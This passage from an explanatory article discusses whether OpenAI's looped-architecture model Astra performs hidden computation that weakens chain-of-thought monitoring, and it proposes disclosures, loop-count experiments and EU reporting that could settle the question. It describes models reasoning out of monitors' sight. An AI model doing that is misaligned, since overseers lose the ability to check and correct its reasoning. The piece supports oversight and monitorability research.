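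OpenAI expects the problem to grow, whatever the cause. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company is becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Pachocki names possible remedies, including monitoring a model's internal activations and getting models to write more in their chain of thought.

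### Disclosures that would settle the dispute

OpenAI could settle the factual question by publishing how many distinct layers Astra has, how many times it runs them and whether its loops share a cache. If OpenAI wants to keep the exact design secret, it could instead publish the kind of verified, relative depth figure that Redwood Research has proposed, calculated for a whole answer.

OpenAI can't answer Greenblatt's questions just by describing Astra. To find out whether more loops improve its performance without written reasoning, OpenAI would have to run it with more loops than it normally uses, both with and without some extra training, and report how much better it does. Greenblatt also asks whether the design makes it much more natural to scale up depth than width in later models. The answer may be in OpenAI's internal scaling experiments, but it can't be found by testing a single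 finished model.

If Astra does have loops, the most informative experiment would vary their number and measure monitorability. The parameters would stay the same, so if the model became much easier to monitor with fewer loops, that would point to hidden computation as a cause. But fewer loops would also make the model less capable, which could itself make it easier to monitor. A fairer comparison would train a standard model with the same depth and similar ability on the same data. If that model were just as hard to monitor, Pachocki and Raschka would be right that looping makes no difference of its own.

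Both sides have already agreed to some disclosure in principle. Pachocki and Greenblatt co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. In it, they asked developers to publish monitorability results in system cards and to consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) recounts. OpenAI has published such results for Astra, but they don't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

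OpenAI must also report to the European Union's AI Office. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a report on each covered model by the time the model reaches the market. According to TNW, the report covers evaluations, safety measures and the findings of external evaluators, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. The samples let outsiders check the company's work, but they reveal little about reasoning that never becomes text.
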